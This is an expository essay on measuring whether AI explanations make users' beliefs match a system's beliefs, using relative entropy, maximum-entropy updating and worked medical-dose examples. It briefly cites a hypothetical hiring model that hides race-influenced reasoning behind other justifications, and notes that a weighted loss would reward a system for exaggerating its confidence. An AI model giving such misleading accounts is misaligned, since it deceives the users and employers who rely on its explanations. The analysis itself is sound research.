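# Whether explanations from AI systems make users' beliefs track what the system knows

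## What would it mean for a user to come to know what an AI system knows?

People who ask an AI system a question often get reasons along with the answer. A chatbot may list the symptoms that point to a diagnosis, and a program that scores loan applications may show which entries on the form affected the score most. An *explanation* here is anything a system says or shows to give reasons for an answer or information relevant to it. Explanations give readers grounds to change their beliefs. Researchers in information theory, philosophy and psychology have studied what readers believe afterwards, which may agree with the system's beliefs, the facts, both or neither.

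Suppose a 20-year-old student at the cinema suddenly gets a very severe headache. He describes it to a chatbot and asks what to do. The chatbot replies that a pain that comes on so fast can mean bleeding around the brain, and that he should get emergency care. His prior belief, before he read the reply, was that a migraine was the most likely cause. His updated belief is whatever he thinks after reading it. The system also has beliefs about the headache, at least in a sense that needs some care, and the pain has an actual cause.

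The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out the usual way to put such beliefs into numbers. A probability is a degree of belief, or credence, so someone who is 80 per cent confident of a migraine has a credence of 0.8 in it. Credences in mutually exclusive possibilities that cover every case cannot be negative and ought to sum to 1. The system's knowledge is then the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible states of the world, whether or not they are accurate. Everyday usage is stricter, since nobody can know a falsehood, but the looser sense lets us distinguish agreement with the system from agreement with the facts.

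The headache example comes from an experiment reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues. The experiment divided ten medical scenarios among 1,298 adults in the UK. Some participants consulted a large language model (a program trained to predict text, like the ones behind ChatGPT), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. When given the whole scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. The models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are now old, and the percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but the experiment is still useful for showing where information was lost. In conversation, the models mentioned a relevant condition only about 66 to 73% of the time,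 partly because users left out symptoms, and users then often left a correct suggestion out of their final answer. A model that has read half the symptoms has different beliefs about the case from one that has read them all, so it makes little sense to ask what "the system" knows without specifying the conversation.

Two participants sent almost the same description of a bleed around the brain. The system advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Anyone who believes the dark-room advice agrees with the system and is dangerously wrong. Other participants correctly disagreed with a model and steered the conversation away from its mistakes. In *Attention to Entropic Communication*, Enßlin, Weidinger and Frank (2024) state that, for any sender and receiver, an honest message informs the receiver about the sender's beliefs, but about the world only if the sender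 is also well informed.

### The world, the answer and the system

The student can take the reply as information about his head, as evidence of whether the chatbot has got this case right, or as evidence of how the chatbot behaves, for instance whether it would have sent him to hospital with a headache that built up over a day. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) found the same three objects of belief across 32 studies that measured people's understanding quantitatively. Every measure concerned the correct answer to the task, where the system errs, or the answers it gives.

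In their notation, f gives the true answer for each case, g gives the system's answer, and z is 1 where the two differ and 0 where they agree. With only two possible answers, anyone who knows the system's answer and whether it is wrong can deduce the truth. For example, if a system wrongly predicts that a defendant will reoffend, the defendant will not. With three or more possible answers, knowing that the system is wrong rules out only one, so the truth remains unknown. Experimenters therefore need a separate question for each function: whether the defendant will reoffend (f), whether the participant accepts the system's prediction (z), and what the system would predict for a given profile (g).

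Which of these is important depends on who is asking. A doctor mostly wants to be right about the patient, while a defendant may care more about whether the system made an error and what would have changed its output. An explanation can also succeed at one and fail at the others. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, imagine a model that interviews job candidates and makes recommendations influenced by race, but justifies them on other grounds. An employer could learn something true about a candidate from that justification and still be badly mistaken about the model. Beliefs about the system's behaviour have to be compared with what the system does, rather than with its own account, which may be wrong.

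### How researchers read off a model's beliefs

A language model takes in some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It writes by drawing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. These probabilities offer one way to measure confidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, gave models multiple-choice questions, read the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescaled them to sum to 1. For short written answers they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of "true". A simpler method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. In an illustration of theirs, the model gives answer C a probability of 0.46, a person who reads its explanation is 0.95 sure of C, and the correct answer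 is A. Here the person matches neither the system nor the facts. (Differences of this kind between human and model confidence lie behind what Steyvers and colleagues call the calibration gap.)

Philosophers have objected to each method. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, point out that a stated percentage is itself randomly sampled, so a model that reports 75% might as easily have reported something else. Another method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 trials out of 100, its confidence is presumably about 95%. But the spread of answers depends on the temperature, a setting outside the model that concentrates probability on the likeliest tokens when it is low and spreads it more evenly when it is high. Keeling and Street allow that the temperature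 from training, typically 1, may be the natural choice, but they still see no positive account of why the frequency of an answer should match a degree of belief.

Token probabilities raise a different difficulty because they belong to strings of text, while beliefs concern propositions. "Yes", "sure" and "absolutely" all affirm the same thing, so a researcher might add up their probabilities. But there is no obvious rule for combining a 70% chance of "yes" with a 12% chance of "probably". Rewording the question also changes the probabilities.

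This last effect can be very large. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five open models on four sets of questions, kept each answer fixed and varied only the text before it. The average token probability of the answers was .149 after a bare question and .732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The ranking of answers also changed, so simple rescaling would not fix the measure. In 8 of the 20 pairings of model and question set, changing the preceding text reversed whether token probability or stated confidence was better calibrated (closer to how often the answers were right).

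One response is to look inside the model. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity just before its answer predicts both its stated confidence and its token-based confidence, and that the two predictions are largely independent. This suggests that each measure captures only part of a richer internal state. Even perfect access to that state would have been a weak guide to the truth, because it separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of only .59, where chance gives .50. Internal measurements can also pick up the wrong thing. Herrmann and Levinstein tested a probe, a small separate program that other researchers had trained to tell true sentences from false ones by reading a model's internal activity. Its accuracy on common facts dropped from over 80% to between 40 and 60% once the test included negated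 sentences, so it had evidently learned to detect something that merely coincided with truth in the original sentences. They therefore argue that anything counted as a belief in a model should be reasonably accurate, cohere across rephrasings and logical combinations, take the same form across subjects, and be used by the model in producing its output.

Some sceptics deny that language models have beliefs, arguing that they only predict sequences of text. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that the goal of a process does not determine how it is achieved. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet humans track the truth in some domains as a by-product. This argument leaves open the possibility that language models have beliefs but does not establish that they do. Keeling and Street, also writing in 2024, judged it plausible that language models have credences but found the evidence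 inconclusive.

Later work has tested whether models at least act as if they had beliefs. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability captured all the model's information about the diagnosis, the decision would add no information about the true diagnosis. The decisions did add some, but little for the strongest models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave a range of models 16 prompts about each case, including requests for a probability, plain decisions and bets. The cases came from kidney-disease screening, the deduction game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments. For highly capable models, a single number inferred from some of the responses predicted the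 others well, and in the best models one stated probability achieved over 90% of that predictive performance. Weaker models were much less consistent. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' measured probabilities are seldom exactly coherent but generally need only modest adjustment to become so.

None of this refutes Keeling and Street, who had in mind mental states that cause behaviour, and Smolin and Wilder expressly leave that question open. But comparing a user with a system requires only a number that predicts what the system will say and do across different ways of asking. For strong current models, a stated probability comes close to being such a number. Steyvers and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 in their multiple-choice experiments, and there is more reason to doubt the read-outs from these much weaker models. A stated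 probability is also specific to one conversation. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason repeatedly about the same case, about half the variation in the stated probabilities came from which line of reasoning the model happened to write first.

### Measuring the distance between two sets of beliefs

Suppose a patient needs 1, 2 or 3 units of a medicine, and a researcher knows that the system gives these doses probabilities of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45. The system might do so if the patient has one of two illnesses, one requiring a low dose and the other a high dose. The user doesn't know which dose is right and starts by giving each a probability of one third.

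| Dose | System's belief (p) | User's prior belief (q) | p × ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.45 | 0.333 | 0.135 |
| 2 units | 0.10 | 0.333 | −0.120 |
| 3 units | 0.45 | 0.333 | 0.135 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.150 |

An expectation value is the average of a quantity, weighted by someone's probabilities. The system's expectation for the dose is 0.45 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.45 × 3 = 2 units. The user's expectation is also 2 units, although the user and the system assign different probabilities to every dose. The system assigns its lowest probability to a dose of 2 units.

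Entropy measures how uncertain a set of probabilities is. To compute it, multiply each probability by its natural logarithm, add up the results and reverse the sign:

H = −Σ p ln p

Entropy is measured here in nits, the natural-logarithm unit of information, equal to about 1.44 bits. Certainty has an entropy of zero. The user's evenly spread beliefs have an entropy of ln 3, or about 1.099 nits, the maximum for three possibilities, and the system's beliefs have about 0.949. Because entropy describes only one set of beliefs at a time, it cannot show whether two sets agree. Someone who assigned the doses probabilities of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 would be exactly as uncertain as the system but hold quite different views.

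Relative entropy, also called Kullback-Leibler divergence, does compare them:

D(p, q) = Σ p ln(p/q)

Enßlin and colleagues describe relative entropy as the information lost when one state of knowledge degrades into another. Replacing the system's beliefs with the user's loses about 0.150 nits, the sum of the last column in the table. A single term can be negative, as the one for 2 units is, but the total never is, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Replacing the user's beliefs with the system's gives a different total, about 0.201 nits, because the average is then weighted by the user's probabilities. Putting the system's beliefs first makes them the standard against which the user's are measured. Enßlin and colleagues also use relative entropy to model the revision as the smallest change to the receiver's beliefs that fits the message.

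The formula does not include the true dose. A user who matches the system's beliefs perfectly raises their credence in the right dose from one third to 0.45 if the patient needs 3 units, but lowers it to 0.10 if the patient needs 2.

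## How can the passage of beliefs from system to user be modelled and measured?

Before the system says anything, replacing its beliefs about the dose with the user's loses 0.150 nits. An explanation should reduce that loss, but whether it does depends on what the message contains and how the user revises their probabilities. Enßlin and colleagues model both for any sender, whom they call Alice, and any receiver, Bob. Applying their model to an AI system and its user assumes that the system has probabilities and reports them in what it says.

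A message in the model consists of a topic, f, which is a quantity that depends on the state of the world, and the sender's expected value for that quantity, d. In "the expected dose is 2 units", f is the dose and d is 2. A message can also give a probability. If f equals 1 when the patient needs 2 units and 0 otherwise, its expected value is the probability that the patient needs 2 units, so d is 0.10 in "there is a 10% chance that you need 2 units". If a topic has several components, d is a list of numbers.

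In the basic model, the receiver trusts the sender fully and adopts her expectation as his own. This does not fully determine his beliefs, because very different beliefs can have the same expectation, as the user's and the system's beliefs about the dose do. Under the maximum-entropy update, he adopts whichever belief consistent with the message is closest to his prior, as measured by relative entropy.

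### Deriving the update

Let q be the user's prior belief and q′ the updated one. The user needs the q′ that makes

D(q′, q) = Σ q′ ln(q′/q)

as small as possible while meeting two conditions, Σ q′f = d and Σ q′ = 1. The standard technique, Lagrange's, subtracts a multiple of each condition from the quantity to be minimised:

Σ q′ ln(q′/q) − μ(Σ q′f − d) − ν(Σ q′ − 1)

At the minimum, a tiny change in the probability of any one state makes no difference to this total. Its derivative with respect to each q′ is therefore zero:

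ln(q′/q) + 1 − μf − ν = 0

Solving for q′ gives q × exp(μf) × exp(ν − 1). The last factor is the same for every state, and its only job is to make the probabilities sum to 1, so it can be written as 1/Z:

q′ = q × exp(μf) / Z, where Z = Σ q × exp(μf)

The user multiplies each prior probability by a factor that depends on f, then rescales. A positive μ favours states with high f, a negative μ favours states with low f, and a μ of zero changes nothing. The right μ makes the user's new expectation of f equal to d. That expectation is the derivative of ln Z with respect to μ, and it always rises with μ because its slope is the variance of f. Exactly one μ therefore works if d lies strictly between the lowest and highest values of f that the user thinks possible.

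Suppose the system tells the user that the expected dose is 2 units. The user already expected 2, so μ is 0, Z is 1, and each dose keeps its probability of one third. The message is true and the user believes it, but the user is still missing all 0.150 nits.

Yu (2025), in *Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Conditioning Under Extended Space*, works through a case in which the message does change the person's beliefs. A person who believes a die is fair, and so expects an average roll of 3.5, learns that the expected roll is 5. The update gives the faces from 1 to 6 probabilities of about 0.021, 0.039, 0.072, 0.136, 0.255 and 0.478. Each probability is about 1.88 times the one before it, which corresponds to a μ of about 0.63.

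The system can convey its beliefs about the dose more accurately by adding a second number, the expected square of the dose, which is 0.45 × 1 + 0.10 × 4 + 0.45 × 9 = 4.9. The topic now has two components, with multipliers of about −6.02 for the dose and 1.50 for its square. Because the expected dose is 2, the probabilities of 1 and 3 units must be equal. If each is a, the probability of 2 units is 1 − 2a. The expected square is then a + 4(1 − 2a) + 9a = 4 + 2a, and setting this to 4.9 gives a = 0.45. The user now believes 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45, exactly as the system does. A chatbot could convey much the same information in ordinary language by saying "you need a low dose or a high one, probably not the middle one".

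### Why a reader might update this way

The argument for the rule is based on consistency. Duersch and Catanach (2019), in *Generalizing Information to the Evolution of Rational Belief*, summarise four axioms, due to Shore and Johnson, that lead to the rule when the new information consists of expectations. First, the same prior and message should always produce a single result. Second, the result should be the same whether the user counts the dose in units or milligrams. Third, the results for two unrelated matters, such as the dose and tomorrow's weather, should be the same whether the user handles them together or separately. Fourth, if the user narrows the possibilities to a subset, the result should be the same whether they do so before or after the update.

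These are standards for a rational reader, and actual readers may reason differently. *Coordination Mechanisms with Partially Specified Probabilities* (2026) presents a theoretical model of people who know only some features of a set of probabilities and fill in the rest using any of a family of rules. One rule is to maximize Shannon entropy, the usual kind. Others use Tsallis or Rényi entropy instead, and may lead to different beliefs from the same information. To predict what a reader will conclude, a sender therefore has to know the reader's rule as well as their prior.

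A deeper worry for Bayesians is that they cannot learn an expected value by conditioning, their ordinary way to learn. Conditioning means discarding the possibilities that an event rules out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. They can condition on "You do not need 2 units", which rules out a dose, but not on "The expected dose is 2.4 units", which rules out none. Yu defends a remedy that the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed in 1985, which is to consider every possible long sequence of die rolls instead of a single roll, treat the sequences as equally probable, and discard those whose average is not close to 5. As the sequences get longer, the share of each face in the remaining ones converges to its maximum-entropy probability.

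Friedman and Shimony found a problem with this in 1971. Before a coherent Bayesian hears a message, their probability for each face must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each message is. For a fair die, that average must be one sixth for every face. But every maximum-entropy belief except the flat one curves upward when plotted against the faces, as the numbers for an expectation of 5 do, and an average of upward curves also curves upward. The average can therefore be flat only if the person gave probability 1, in advance, to hearing 3.5. By the same argument, the user with flat beliefs about three doses would have to be practically sure beforehand that the system would report 2.

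Yu replies that the result may be harmless, since almost all long sequences of fair rolls do average close to 3.5, and in an infinite space an event with probability 1 still leaves the alternatives possible. Yu also argues that any objection to the result applies equally to every method of enlarging the space so that a reported expectation becomes an event. The reply is more convincing for dice than for patients, because a patient needs a dose only once, and someone who consults a medical system usually expects that it might report any of several figures.

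Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities* (2014), discuss the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a game-show host who knows where the car is opens a door without it. The contestant needs probabilities for the car's location and for which door the host will open in each case. A user with similar expectations about an AI system, for instance that it recommends caution whatever the symptoms, should condition on the fact that the system gave that message, and may reach different beliefs from those the maximum-entropy update would produce. The maximum-entropy update is more plausible for a user who has no such expectations and only the content of the message to go on.

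### Why relative entropy measures what was lost

Relative entropy has so far served as a measure of distance without much argument. Leike and Enßlin (2016), in *Optimal Belief Approximation*, derive it from the embarrassment a message later causes its sender. The message leaves the receiver with the probabilities q′, and the sender suffers a loss when the true state comes to light. Since she does not yet know the true state, she judges each message by her expected loss under her own probabilities p.

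They place two main requirements on the loss. The first is locality, which means that the loss depends only on the probability the message gave to what actually happened. If the patient turns out to need 3 units, it doesn't matter how the message divided the remaining probability between 1 and 2. The second is properness, which means that a sender who is free to convey anything expects the lowest loss when she conveys exactly what she believes.

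These suffice to fix the formula. Let ℓ(x) be the loss when the true state had probability x. The expected loss is Σ p ℓ(q′), and the probabilities q′ must sum to 1, which again calls for a multiplier, λ. Setting the derivative with respect to each q′ to zero gives p × ℓ′(q′) + λ = 0, where ℓ′ is the slope of ℓ. By properness this must hold when q′ equals p, so

ℓ′(p) = −λ/p

and the function with that slope is

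ℓ(x) = −λ ln x + constant

*Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) calls a proper loss "honest" and a local one "fair", and states that the logarithmic loss is the only one that is both, apart from changes of scale and starting point. The multiplier that sets the scale has to be positive for the sender's own belief to give the smallest loss, and setting it to 1 measures the loss in nits.

A sender who passes on her beliefs perfectly still expects a loss of −Σ p ln p, the entropy of her own beliefs, because she is uncertain herself. Calibration, in the sense that Enßlin and colleagues give the word here, requires a perfect message to have an expected loss of zero. (This is unrelated to the calibration of stated probabilities.) Subtracting the entropy leaves

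−Σ p ln q′ + Σ p ln p = Σ p ln(p/q′) = D(p, q′)

With only two possible states, locality rules nothing out, because the probability of one state determines that of the other. To cover this case, Leike and Enßlin also require that splitting one state into several finer ones leaves the ranking of messages unchanged.

Locality is the easiest of the requirements to dispute. Suppose the right dose is 3 units, and one user assigns probabilities of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 to doses of 1, 2 and 3 units, while another assigns 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45. Under a local score, both suffer the same loss, although the first user put most of the remaining probability on the neighbouring dose, where a mistake might do less harm. The Brier score, which uses squared differences between probabilities, is proper without being local. Enßlin and colleagues also arrive at a squared difference in one scenario, where the sender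 wants to help the receiver act well but does not know which action suits the receiver best in each situation. Relative entropy is the right score for someone who cares only about the probability given to the truth.

Enßlin and colleagues show that relative entropy is no longer proper if its terms are weighted so that some states count for more than others. Suppose that mistakes matter twice as much when the patient needs 3 units. The weighted loss is then smallest when the user's beliefs are proportional to the weights times the system's probabilities, which gives about 0.31, 0.07 and 0.62. A system that minimised this loss would try to make the user 62% sure of 3 units while being only 45% sure itself. Enßlin and colleagues instead multiply both the system's and the user's probabilities by the weights, rescale each set to sum to 1, and take the relative entropy between the results. This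 score is smallest when the system's and user's probabilities agree, so the system no longer gains by exaggerating.

The result also depends on the order of the two beliefs in the formula. Leike and Enßlin consider a sender whose beliefs have two equal peaks, at −3 and 3, and who can convey only a single bell curve. Minimising D(sender, receiver) yields a broad curve that covers both peaks. Minimising D(receiver, sender) yields a narrow curve around one of them, so the receiver may become very confident of a value near 3 even though the calculation could equally have settled near −3. The system's beliefs about the dose also have two peaks, so a reply that confidently recommended 3 units would make the same mistake.

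### Measuring how much the user gained

The distance that remains after an explanation does not show what the explanation achieved, since the user may have started close to the system or far from it. Enßlin (2025), in *Quantifying imperfect cognition via achieved information gain*, compares the distance before with the distance after:

achieved gain = D(p, q) − D(p, q′) = Σ p ln(q′/q)

The gain is zero if the user's beliefs stay the same and negative if they move further from the system's. It reaches its maximum, the ideal gain D(p, q), when the user's beliefs match the system's exactly. Enßlin defines cognitive fidelity as the ratio of achieved gain to ideal gain. It is 1 for a perfect transfer and has no lower limit.

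Users cannot see the system's probabilities, so they can only compare their own beliefs before and after the explanation. The apparent gain, D(q′, q), measures how far those beliefs have moved, and it is positive after any change, good or bad.

Suppose the user hears that the dose is "2 on average", takes this to mean "probably 2", and assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Their expected dose is still 2, as the system said. The apparent gain is 0.2 × ln(0.1/0.333) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.333), or about 0.46 nits. But the system gives a combined probability of 0.9 to the two doses that the user now considers less likely, so the achieved gain is 0.9 × ln(0.1/0.333) + 0.1 × ln(0.8/0.333), or about −1.00 nits.

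| What the user takes the message to be | Belief in 1, 2 and 3 units | Remaining distance (nits) | Achieved gain (nits) | Apparent gain (nits) | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected dose is 2 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.150 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected dose is 2, expected square is 4.9 | 0.45, 0.10, 0.45 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 1 |
| Probably 2 units | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 1.146 | −0.996 | 0.460 | −6.7 |

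This user feels better informed than the one who matched the system exactly, but their beliefs are now more than seven times as far from the system's as they were at the start. All three users would have received full marks on a test of the expected dose alone.

The achieved and apparent gains agree in the first two rows because of the form of the update. After a maximum-entropy update, ln(q′/q) equals μf − ln Z. If the message was honest, the system's expectation of f is d, so averaging this expression over the system's probabilities gives μd − ln Z. The update makes the user's expectation d as well, so averaging over the user's new probabilities gives the same value. Since the apparent gain is never negative, the achieved gain isn't either. An honest message may therefore fail to bring a maximum-entropy user's beliefs closer to the system's, but it cannot move them further away. A negative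 achieved gain means that the message misreported the system's expectation or that the user did not make a maximum-entropy update.

Enßlin derives the measure from axioms close to those for the loss, except that calibration now means the gain is zero when the receiver does not update. Duersch and Catanach had derived the same formula from different postulates in 2019. They interpreted it as the information in a change of belief "in the view of" a third belief. Their example is a program that reads handwritten digits. It gave each digit a probability of 10% before seeing an image of a zero, and gave zero a probability of 95.2% afterwards. The relative entropy between the new and old beliefs is 3.02 bits, whatever the image shows. When they deliberately labelled the image a 3 and took the label as the standard, their measure gave −7.11 bits. After they corrected the label, it gave 3.25 bits,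 although the program's beliefs had not changed.

The choice of standard also determines whether the gain measures agreement with the system or agreement with the facts. If the patient needs 2 units, the user who moved to 0.8 has gained ln(0.8/0.333), or 0.88 nits, measured against the truth, while the user who matched the system exactly has lost 1.20. If the right dose is 1 or 3 units, the first user has lost 1.20 nits and the second has gained 0.30. The achieved gain of −1.00 is the average of the first user's two possible results, weighted by the system's probabilities, so its accuracy as a forecast of that user's progress towards the truth depends on how accurate those probabilities are.

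Exaggeration can still produce a gain if the user's initial belief is far enough from what the system knows. Enßlin imagines a weather reporter who knows that the chance of rain is 64%, at a station that rounds to the nearest 10%. Announcing 60% gives an audience that believes 50% a gain of 0.052 bits, with a fidelity of 91.5%, and an audience that believes 10% a gain of 1.23 bits, with a fidelity of 99.6%. Even announcing 90% would improve the beliefs of an audience that started below about 30%. An overconfident explanation may therefore help users who were badly mistaken and harm those who were nearly right, and an average over all users can hide the harm.

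Experimenters often use simpler measures. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports an experiment that recorded how far participants moved toward or away from the AI's stance, and classed it as reinforcement when participants who already agreed with the AI became more convinced. Suppose a system and a user are both 60% sure of a claim, and the user becomes 95% sure after reading a fluent argument for it. By that measure the user has moved toward the AI, but the achieved gain is about −0.56 nits, because the user's confidence matched the system's before the argument and no longer does.

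Computing the gain requires the user's probabilities before (q) and after (q′) the explanation, as well as the system's. If the system's probabilities cannot be written out in full, Enßlin suggests drawing samples from them and averaging ln(q′/q) over the samples. For a language model, repeated answers could serve as the samples, though Keeling and Street question whether the frequency of an answer amounts to a degree of belief. Where the true answers are known, they can be the standard instead. Enßlin shows that, averaged over many cases, this gives the same result as using the correct probabilities given the available evidence, which he calls the ideal belief. An AI system's probabilities may well not be correct in that sense, and then the average based on true answers can differ from the average based on the system's probabilities.

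Gains also add up over a conversation. If a first reply achieves 0.05 nits and a follow-up another 0.08, the total is 0.13, as long as the researcher uses the same system probabilities throughout. But if a user answers 0% for a dose that the system gives a probability above zero, the achieved gain is minus infinity. Conditioning on later evidence cannot raise the user's probability, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. Many people who type "0%" presumably mean "very unlikely", so a researcher has to decide how to treat such answers before averaging.

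### How well do ordinary sentences fit?

Explanations seldom mention expectation values, but Enßlin and colleagues argue that many everyday messages can be expressed in terms of them. Their example is "Tomorrow's weather should be alright". They number bad, alright and good weather −1, 0 and 1, and read "alright" as an expectation of 0 and "should" as a variance of 1/4. A recipient who starts with equal probabilities then updates to 1/8 for bad, 3/4 for alright and 1/8 for good. If the message says "might" instead of "should", they read the variance as 1/2, and the probabilities become 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

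They say they chose the numbers themselves. They call such a translation a language embedding, point out that sender and receiver need the same one, and leave open whether every message can be expressed as expectations. The user who went from "2 on average" to "probably 2" is an example of what happens when the embeddings differ. The maximum-entropy update produces probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 from an expected dose of 2 and an expected square of 4.2. The system's expected square is 4.9, so this user can be described as updating flawlessly on a message the system did not send. In that case, a clearer sentence would have prevented the error, even with no improvement in the user's reasoning, which would not have helped.

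Conditional statements fit the form but can have odd effects. *Probability Update* (Grove and Halpern, 2013) discusses a puzzle that Bas van Fraassen took from the film *Private Benjamin*. Red and Blue territory each have a headquarters area and a second company area. Judy Benjamin is lost and thinks she is equally likely to be in any of the four areas. Headquarters then radios that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the headquarters area. Most people feel that this should not change her belief about whether she is in Red territory, but the maximum-entropy update lowers the probability of Red from 0.5 to about 0.467. The further the stated odds are from even, the more the probability of Red falls, because giving Red less weight reduces the overall revision to her beliefs.

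Grünwald and Halpern report that conditioning in a suitably enlarged space keeps each Blue area at one quarter, which they consider arguably more intuitive. AI explanations are full of conditionals, such as "if this is a migraine, it will most likely ease within a day". A reader who updated by maximum entropy would become slightly less confident that this is a migraine. By the argument above, the reader's beliefs would still not move away from the system's overall if the conditional honestly reported what the system believed. But few people would reason like this, and a model of real users should probably not assume that they do.

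Reasons are harder still to translate. "A headache that comes on suddenly is more likely to be a bleed" compares two probabilities without giving either, so it supplies no value for d. A researcher could make up a number, but that would add information the sender never gave. They could instead replace the equation with an inequality and look for the smallest change that satisfies it, but that goes beyond the basic model. An explanation can also introduce a possibility the reader had never thought of. The model can't represent this, because it assumes that sender and receiver share one list of possible states, and the update only rescales probabilities the reader already has. If a student had never heard of bleeding around the brain, the model would leave out the most valuable part of the chatbot's reply, which is that such bleeding is a possible cause.

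## When do the user's beliefs end up the same as the system's?

Sometimes the system only has to give one number for the user's beliefs to match its own. Suppose a user thinks they are equally likely to need 1, 2 or 3 units, and the system tells them there is a 10% chance they need 2. The user accepts the figure and, having no reason to favour 1 unit over 3, divides the other 90% equally between them. The user's probabilities for 1, 2 and 3 units are now 45%, 10% and 45%, the same as the system's.

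Enßlin and colleagues show that a sender who can write a message of any length can in principle transfer her beliefs exactly to a maximum-entropy reader. For an AI system to do this with a user, the user must take the message at face value and change their beliefs only as much as it requires. The message must also cover enough topics, the user's prior must not rule out anything the system considers possible, and the user and the system must mean the same things by the same words. Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

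A user who thinks the chatbot is as likely to have made the figure up as to have reported it truthfully ends midway between their old beliefs and those they would hold if they fully trusted the message, which still closes about two thirds of the gap. Partial trust does more harm to a user who cannot consider two possibilities at once. *A Reputation Game Simulation* (Enßlin, Kainz and Boehm, 2021) models agents whose beliefs can have only one peak. When an agent half trusts a message that strongly contradicts what it believes, an accurate belief would have two peaks, one for each version. The agent has to combine them into one, which leaves it much closer to knowing nothing.

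A user can also trust the message completely and overreact. A user who is told "There is a 10% chance that you need 2 units" might assign 0.70 to the low dose, 0.10 to 2 units and 0.20 to the high dose. These beliefs fit the message, but neither the message nor a flat prior favours the low dose, and the user ends up slightly further from the system than before. A user who hears only that the expected dose is 2 units doesn't change their beliefs, because the expected dose conveys too little of what the system knows.

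The worst outcome occurs when the user has ruled out a possibility that the system has not. Suppose a user has ruled out 3 units, gives the other two doses equal probability, and then hears that the expected dose is 2. The only belief that fits is certainty of 2 units, the dose the system considers least likely. Enßlin points out that correcting someone who gives the truth a probability of zero would take an infinite amount of information. If the user had given 3 units even a one-in-a-million chance, the system could have corrected the user's beliefs by listing all three probabilities. It is harmless for the user to allow a possibility that the system has ruled out, since the user can drop it as soon as the message gives it a probability of zero.

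Differences in wording can mislead users without their noticing. A user who counts in half-unit tablets may hear "a 10% chance of two" and think of a dose of 1 unit. They then assign a probability of 0.10 to that dose and 0.45 to each of the other two. Enßlin and colleagues suggest that such differences in convention partly explain why people from different cultures misunderstand each other even when they share a language.

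| What goes wrong | What the user hears | Updated belief in 1, 2 and 3 units | Distance from the system (nits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% chance of 2 units | 0.45, 0.10, 0.45 | 0 |
| The user only half trusts the message | 10% chance of 2 units | 0.392, 0.217, 0.392 | 0.048 |
| The user changes more than necessary | 10% chance of 2 units | 0.70, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.166 |
| The topic is too poor | Expected dose is 2 units | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.150 |
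| The user has ruled out 3 units | Expected dose is 2 units | 0, 1, 0 | infinite |
| The user means something else by "two" | 10% chance of 2 units | 0.10, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.526 |

A more detailed message can make up for flaws in how a reader forms beliefs. If the system lists every probability it assigns, any reader who accepts the list ends up with the system's beliefs, whatever rule they follow. The less the message contains, the more the reader's beliefs depend on how they fill in the rest.

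### Which topics are enough

The form of the maximum-entropy update shows exactly when a short message will do. With topics f₁ to fₖ, the update formula becomes

q′ = q × exp(μ₁f₁ + … + μₖfₖ) / Z

For the user to match the system, q′ must equal p. Dividing by q and taking logarithms gives

ln(p/q) = μ₁f₁ + … + μₖfₖ − ln Z

The last term is the same in every state. So the user's belief can match the system's exactly only if the logarithm of the ratio of the system's belief to the user's prior is a constant plus a weighted sum of the topics.

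This is also sufficient. Suppose that ln(p/q) has this form, and let r be any belief that fits an honest message. Then

D(r, q) = Σ r ln(r/p) + Σ r ln(p/q) = D(r, p) + D(p, q)

The second sum depends only on the expected values of the topics, which are the same under r and p, so it equals D(p, q). Since D(r, p) is positive unless r equals p, the system's belief is the closest to the prior of all the beliefs that fit the message, and the user adopts it.

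For the user with flat beliefs, ln(p/q) is 0.300 for 1 unit, −1.204 for 2 and 0.300 for 3. If the topic is whether the dose is 2 units, f is 0, 1 and 0, so ln(p/q) equals 0.300 − 1.504f and the message succeeds. If the topic is the dose itself, f is 1, 2 and 3, so a constant plus a multiple of f changes by the same amount from each dose to the next. But ln(p/q) falls and then rises, so no statement about the expected dose can succeed for this user.

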